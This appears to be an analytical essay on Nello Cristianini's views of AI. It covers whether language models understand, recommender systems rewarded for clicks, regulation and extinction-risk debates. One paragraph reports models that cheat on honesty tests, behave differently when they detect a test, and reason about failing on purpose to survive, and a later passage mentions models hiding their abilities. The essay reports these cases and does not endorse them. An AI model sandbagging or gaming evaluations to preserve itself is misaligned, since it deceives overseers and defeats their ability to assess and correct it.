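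Tesio had a good question, though. A few days earlier, in a debate on the same list, *Re: Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (Attardi, Nardelli, Vetere and others, 2026), Attardi had said there were many results that no model could get by reorganising its data. Tesio asked him for a couple of reproducible examples, and shortly before midnight on the same day Nardelli complained that none had come.

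The Olympiad problem about sunny lines is a possible example, though it is one result from one competition and Tesio wanted examples that others could reproduce. Cristianini points out in *Forma mentis* that all Olympiad problems are new, and Donghi adds that no mind, biological or artificial, could have met this one in that form before, so an archive of earlier texts could not have contained a ready-made answer. Tesio could reply that the systems recombined known mathematics, but mathematicians do that too, and "decompression" explains nothing if it includes such work.

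Nardelli's position is harder to refute. He had promoted the open letter that started the debate, *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* ("a realistic view of artificial intelligence"), which several dozen academics had signed. According to the letter, models that seem to reason are combining patterns learned from data, and they do not build models of the world "in the sense in which human beings do". But Nardelli told the list that mathematics is an exception, because there a description in words can be enough, so an Olympiad proof doesn't count against his position. In other fields, he argued, a description can't replace reality. A simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, and someone who has read every novel but never felt love or hatred understands nothing of the world.

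Attardi refused to sign. He argued that nobody knows what understanding "in the human sense" is, so it makes little sense to deny it to a machine, and that what counts is whether the machine can do the job. Guido Vetere, who also refused, pointed out that people know the Earth is round mostly from texts. He added that current systems are more than language models, since they consult a forecasting service when asked about tomorrow's weather in Paris. Another member, Silvia, wondered whether the system still uses probabilities to get the forecast. In many systems it does, because the language model writes the request to the service. Vetere's example is therefore better evidence that predicted words can connect a model to the world than that something else has replaced prediction.

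None of these three was discussing Cristianini, whose article came out five days after the exchange began. In the later thread, at least one subscriber, signing as Giancarlo, defended him outright, calling his position logical and prescient and posting a long reading list. Tesio replied by recommending science fiction.

### "Not parrots, but not persons either"

Critics call a language model a "stochastic parrot" when they think it repeats patterns of words without understanding them. Cristianini writes in *Forma mentis*, in a passage that Donghi quotes, that we must get used to intelligences that are "not parrots, but not persons either". In 2024 the publisher of *Machina sapiens* had asked, in a blurb that Heos.it reprinted, whether we set out to build something and are creating someone, and Cristianini's answer is that we are not creating someone.

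Cristianini instead proposes an ethology of machines, the study of AI systems by observation and experiment, as biologists study animals. One difficulty is that a model may notice that it is being studied. Some models write out a private chain of reasoning before they answer, and *Forma mentis* describes models that use it to cheat on honesty tests or to behave differently when they detect a test. In one OpenAI experiment, a model reasoned that it should fail on purpose to survive.

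To answer whether such a model really wants to survive, Cristianini cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a chess computer if doing so helps us explain and predict its moves. This is hard to reconcile with the Dallas example. Dennett's test requires only useful predictions, so a model can pass it without anyone finding Texas inside. If finding Texas matters, then understanding depends on what happens inside the model, and the test is not enough. An ethologist can study behaviour first and then look for its cause, but Cristianini would still have to say which kind of evidence justifies the word "understand".

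The list member who posts as Karlessi liked the aim of opening up the black boxes, but objected that Cristianini complained about humanising machines and then wrote of artificial neurons that "recognise concepts". He thinks machines have no thoughts, and that scientists should coin new terms for what they do have.

Pino Donghi's four articles for Doppiozero show what one sympathetic reader took from Cristianini's commentary. In *ChatGPT*, Donghi (2023) wrote that artificial intelligence does not think, "much less" understand. He was drawing on a lecture Cristianini gave in November 2021, and admitted to plagiarising him rather too much. In 2024 Donghi agreed that the line between understanding language and understanding the world was arbitrary, and in 2025 he accepted that machines might surpass us in intelligence while lacking consciousness and will. By August 2026 he was opening with Dallas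 and making fun of the "reassuring conviction" that AI is only a stochastic parrot.

The flat denial in 2023 that machines understand is in Donghi's words, so these articles do not reliably show how Cristianini's own view developed. According to Donghi, the lecture's theme was that *researchers* had stopped trying to understand language before imitating it, which does not rule out a machine that ends up understanding something.

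Even so, between 2023 and 2024 Cristianini went from saying that machines predict without understanding to saying that they have an understanding of their own, mainly because his standard example had changed from YouTube to ChatGPT. He has since refined the claim, basing it first on the problems the machines solve and later on their internal representations. He has held throughout that intelligence doesn't need consciousness, but he has become slightly less categorical in denying that the machines are conscious. In 2024 he told Di Giacomo that their understanding came without consciousness, and in *Forma mentis* he writes of a machine that "almost certainly" has none.

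## Who controls AI, and what AI controls

"Social control of AI" can mean the control societies have over AI through laws, inspections and public debate, or the control AI has over people by choosing what they see and learning from how they react. Cristianini talks about both. They are connected because when a parliament wants to restrain a large platform, that company's software also selects much of the voters' news.

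Cristianini was already raising both questions in 2017, in a keynote lecture on media and AI at the European Parliament for its science and technology panel, STOA. "We have created a new medium, one that looks back at us", he said (quoted in the University of Bristol's *STOA Lecture 2017*). He argued that people thought they had got rid of intermediaries but had replaced them with an algorithm. *How should we manage media in the age of artificial intelligence?* (Boucher, Kritikos and Lawrie, 2017) reports that he also warned of data brokers and targeted election campaigns. He saw promise in the EU's new data protection law, the GDPR, which was to apply from the following year. But he wanted "new ideas, laws and technologies" to go with it, and not another round of box-ticking like the one that followed the rules on cookies. He sat on STOA's international advisory board from 2020 to 2024,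 so his audience has included lawmakers.

### A wish for clicks

Cristianini begins his account of how recommender systems steer people with a change in how clicks were interpreted. In his 2019 chapter *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence*, he quotes the designers of an early document search system, who recorded which results users opened instead of asking them which were good. This was reasonable because each user had typed a query and read a detailed abstract before clicking. Recommender systems applied the same technique to users who had not asked for anything, and the business model shifted from satisfying users to persuading them. He calls clicks a "misaligned proxy", an easily measured substitute for something harder to observe, which it may no longer match.

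An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a site can show 1,000 people one of two videos. Video A gets clicks from 15% of them, and four out of five who click regret it. Video B gets clicks from only 10%, but four out of five who click are glad they watched.

| | Clicks | Glad | Regretful | Glad minus regretful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 150 | 30 | 120 | −90 |
| Video B | 100 | 80 | 20 | +60 |

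A system rewarded for clicks shows A. If it were rewarded based on the last column, it would show B. But to fill in that column, the company would have to ask people how they felt afterwards, and learning from clicks became popular because companies didn't have to ask.

Cristianini illustrates this kind of failure with "The Monkey's Paw", the W. W. Jacobs story in which a father wishes on a magic paw for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. The father gets exactly what he asked for, but in a way he never thought to rule out.

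The comparison with machines comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. *Macchine e noi*, by the historian of political thought Bonasera (2025), quotes a passage of *La scorciatoia* in which Cristianini writes that Wiener's fears could now come true, because statistical algorithms assess risks in decisions about individuals even when the stakes are very high. Cristianini adds that the damage has so far been limited.

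He gave Anthony a more ordinary version in January 2024. A machine has the job of increasing clicks on a site that shows short videos to teenagers. It learns by trial and error which tricks work, and may learn to exploit a particular child's weaknesses. Cristianini asked how the machine could detect that it was doing harm while it was succeeding at its task. He thought the problem was worse with systems like GPT, which may choose their own intermediate goals.

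Cristianini cites the real case of Molly Russell, who died at 14. He recalled in *The Conversation* that the coroner in 2022 partly blamed an algorithm that had shown her harmful material she had not asked for.

Jacobs's story fits the machines better than the people who run them. The father in it could not have known what his wish would lead to, but a company can look at its results and change the reward. If it knows that viewers regret video A and keeps showing it, the problem is the company's choice rather than a machine taking an instruction literally.

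### Social machines

A recommender system also learns from all its users at once, which connects it to Cristianini's idea of the social machine. In the definition Bonasera quotes, a social machine is any system that includes human beings, each doing a narrow, well-defined task, and in which a rigid infrastructure, now usually digital, mediates and limits their interaction. His example is the ESP game, in which two players who cannot communicate see the same picture and type words to describe it, trying to choose the same word. They are playing to win, but each match gives the operator a label for the picture, and a program learns to recognise images from these labels.

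The players don't need to know or care about this. Cristianini compares the result to Adam Smith's invisible hand, by which people pursuing their own ends produce an outcome none of them intended. In a March 2023 interview with AIhub, he went further and asked whether the social machines formed by billions of users might count as superhuman intelligent agents.

It is easier to accept the description than to answer that question. In the example of the two videos, everyone who clicks on A makes the system more likely to show it to the next person, so viewers help steer one another, whether or not anyone calls the whole arrangement intelligent. The effect on society may therefore be more than the sum of the effects on individuals, which makes it hard to measure by studying people one at a time.

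### Too few studies

In 2023 Cristianini complained that hardly anyone was measuring these effects. He told AIhub that some people worried about users' emotional wellbeing and others about addiction or polarisation, but asked how many studies had been completed and what they had found. The Università di Milano-Bicocca's *How Machines Became Intelligent Without Thinking in a Human Way* (2023) lists the long-term psychological, social and cultural consequences of personalised content among the topics of his public conversation in Milan the next day. Ten months later he told Anthony that he still did not see enough research, which he regarded as a job for psychologists, and suggested that someone at LSE might like to help.

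Two experiments published in 2025 supply part of what he wanted. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues, compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, but users did not prefer the political posts it picked. This is close to the case of video A. Ranking posts instead by what users said they wanted reduced the hostility, but it may also have shown them more of what they already agreed with.

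In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues tested whether the ranking changes people's attitudes. During the 2024 American presidential campaign, they used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). Moving hostile political posts up or down for ten days shifted users' feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So a feed can change people's attitudes, at least slightly, but the experiment was short and Cristianini was asking about effects over years.

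He also told AIhub that "we should really clarify all the facts" before regulation could be effective. Taken literally, this would delay regulation for a very long time, because the companies hold most of the data. Two months later he wrote that the time for new legislation had come. The two positions are compatible if the law helps to produce the facts, as the EU's Digital Services Act does by requiring the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to their data.

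### Good laws and old shortcuts

"We need good laws, not doomsaying", Cristianini wrote in that May 2023 article. He argued that laws are needed because AI changed long ago and legislation and culture did not follow. He opposed doomsaying because he thought a debate about what people want from AI should start from the machines that exist.

He expects good laws to be difficult to write, because the problems come from the same shortcuts that made the technology work. These systems depend on personal data, so a rule against collecting it threatens the whole method. A program that learned its behaviour from examples may contain no explicit rules for an inspector to read. A system built to find out what makes people click is poorly suited to keeping harmful but attractive material away from them.

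In 2023 Italy's privacy authority blocked ChatGPT, objecting that OpenAI had gathered personal data from the web without a legal basis and that the chatbot gave out false information. Cristianini thought this could have become a serious challenge to the entire approach behind ChatGPT. The dispute ended with disclaimers and changes to the terms and conditions, and he suggested it might be a preview of later struggles. The outcome closely resembled the box-ticking he had warned the European Parliament about six years earlier.

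By November 2023 the University of Bath was advertising a talk in which Cristianini would argue that technical shortcuts "limit the options of regulators", and he used the same abstract at LSE in February. "Limit" is a little strong, because in *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* he describes most of the options as still available but more expensive. He borrows the programmers' term "technical debt", the extra work that a quick solution leaves for later, and calls AI's version "ethical debt". A company can pay for data, survey its users or rebuild a system. Only in some cases, he writes, might it prove impossible to offer an equivalent service in an acceptable way, and then lawmakers and the public should be told plainly what they would be giving up.

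Regulators can also restrict where a company uses a system, or hold the company responsible for the results, regardless of how the program works inside. Cristianini accepts this kind of rule. "Licences and inspections are not a taboo", he told Schiaffonati at the end of 2023. He rejected switching the machines off as impossible and irresponsible, because societies have already dismantled part of what came before AI, their competitors have no reason to give it up, and many people benefit from it in medicine, education and free translation. He said that machines must adapt to people when a choice has to be made.

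### Extinction

At the end of May 2023, a group of prominent AI researchers and executives signed a 22-word statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Cristianini replied in *The Conversation*, in an article that Stuff (2023) reprinted in South Africa. He wrote that he had met and respected many of the signatories, but that they had offered "no tangible scenario". The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, listed eight kinds of risk, including manipulated news and oppressive regimes. He agreed that these were awful, but could not see how any of them except weapons would kill eight billion people. The main worry about weapons seemed to be chemical ones, which are already banned.

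Cristianini wanted those who raised the alarm to explain how AI could lead to extinction, because otherwise there was nothing to act on. This is sensible as advice on how to talk to the public. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had been asked twice in the US Senate for his worst case and had said only that things could "go quite wrong".

The argument is weaker as a claim about the size of the risk, as Cristianini's own stories show. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" could not have described the accident at the factory before he made his wish. AlphaGo's creators could not explain the moves that beat them. If capable machines reach their goals by routes nobody foresaw, the lack of a detailed scenario is not very reassuring. A society also doesn't need one before it can act, since the licences and inspections he endorsed six months later would be useful against dangers nobody has yet described.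 A ban on chemical weapons does not stop anyone from designing them.

### From optimism to prudence, and after

Cristianini blames part of the confusion on the way people talk about AI. In the abstract for LSE, he complained that media coverage seems to assume AI appeared out of the blue. If people believe that, they are less likely to ask who made the decisions behind it. *Paolo Traverso's interview with Nello Cristianini* (FBK Magazine, 2023) also ends with the topic of the media.

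In early 2024 Cristianini told Anthony that he was "very optimistic", partly because his students were so thoughtful and partly because laws were on their way. Societies had ruined the environment before acting, he said, but this time they were acting first. By late August, in an interview with Capocci in *il manifesto*, he was stressing prudence. This was only a change of emphasis, since he had also told Anthony that people needed to be vigilant.

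Three weeks later he shared a stage in Trani with Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who had steered the EU's AI Act through Parliament, and Francesco Specchia, a journalist from the right-wing daily *Libero*. The Act had come into force that August, but the organisers built the evening around the "secret of knowledge" and whether it was now in the hands of our creatures. The law did not come up when Di Giacomo interviewed Cristianini beforehand. Asked whether a machine might one day teach students, Cristianini said that he avoids machines even in supermarkets and airports, and that the best part of Trani would be talking to people face to face.

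At the 2025 debate in Rimini, Cristianini spoke alongside Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan who has advised both the Vatican and the Italian government on AI. The debate's title contrasted a "digital desert" with "new constructions", echoing the theme of that year's Meeting. Radio Radicale categorized its recording under topics including ethics, Catholicism, controls and prevention. How both events were advertised is much better documented than what the speakers said to each other.

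His books of those years show a clearer shift. *Sovrumano*, in a closing passage quoted by Donghi, imagines people meeting something superior to themselves with hope, faith and "dignified resistance". *Forma mentis* asks whether we can trust machines without understanding how they think. In 2023 his examples of danger were mostly companies' recommender systems and badly chosen goals. By 2026 they included models that hide their abilities, which is much closer to what the signatories of the extinction statement feared.

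That does not mean he has come round to their view. According to Donghi's review of *Forma mentis*, Cristianini recommends a new science for studying the machines. The review reports no forecast of catastrophe and no proposal for a law. Cristianini sounds more concerned about the models than he did in 2023, but his call for legislation is less prominent.

### Who owns the machines

Berardi thinks all of this misses the main problem. After reading Cristianini's conversation with D'Isa, he complained that neither man had discussed who owns, funds and develops AI, and therefore what it is for. He preferred Humpty Dumpty's view that the meaning of words depends on who is master. Berardi thinks the masters of AI are the military establishments of the great powers, with finance as the other big customer. He finds proposals for a moratorium laughable because each power expects its rivals to continue,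 so none will stop.

He gives no figures for military funding, and he had not yet read *Machina sapiens*. The charge is too broad when applied to Cristianini's work as a whole. According to the abstract for LSE, the current revolution began when business models, available data and scientific paradigms "became aligned", and *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* describes how designers gradually moved from serving users to serving advertisers. Cristianini therefore does consider ownership, since he explains a machine's goals by how its owner earns money.

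But advertising, which explains why a system shows video A, does not explain a weapon. "The Monkey's Paw" is about a wish that goes wrong, whereas Berardi fears wishes that armies make and machines grant exactly as intended, so better-chosen goals would not help. Cristianini remarks that competitors have no reason to abandon AI, and Berardi starts from the same premise. Cristianini concludes that societies must regulate, while Berardi concludes that nothing can be done. Cristianini does not explain how a national law would restrain the state that passed it. That question became less abstract in early 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic clashed with the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, over using Claude for mass surveillance and for lethal weapons without human control. Donghi himself brings up the clash in his review of a book about how machines think.

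Bonasera makes a related criticism more patiently, after reading the first three books. He admires their clarity and the way they avoid both optimism and pessimism about technology. But he objects that in his history, Cristianini describes technical progress as a race past one barrier after another, and brings in politics only when a machine behaves in a way nobody can understand or control. Cristianini asks how to stop machines from violating social norms, while Bonasera wants to know how machines confirm and reproduce those norms when they are working properly.

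The argument depends on the word "environment". For Cristianini, an agent is intelligent if it acts well in its environment. But the environment of a language model or a recommender system consists of data that a particular society produced, and that data reflects the society's inequalities. Google Translate's rendering of nurses as feminine and doctors as masculine is a small example. Cristianini discusses such cases, and he told the European Parliament in 2017 that data from the wild had led to discrimination. He tends to treat them as faults to repair, while Bonasera sees a machine passing on the social relations it learned from and making them look natural. Bonasera also wanted more on the environment that AI creates, especially how it changes the working conditions of millions of people and where public and private research money goes.

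He then connects the social machine with the economist Friedrich Hayek's account of the market as a spontaneous order. The market and the social machine are both systems whose purposes escape the people inside them, and neoliberal politics rose in the same years as statistical AI. Bonasera rightly avoids reducing one history to the other, since two developments can occur in the same decade without being closely related.

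The comparison is more useful for showing how a social machine differs from the invisible hand. Somebody at YouTube decides whether to reward clicks, viewing time or something else, whereas nobody sets the goal of a market. Bonasera himself points out that setting the program's goals remains central, however opaque its behaviour. Cristianini's definition is compatible with this, because a rigid infrastructure has to belong to someone. Users may not have planned what a social machine does to them, but its owner chose what it is rewarded for, and a law can require the owner to choose differently.
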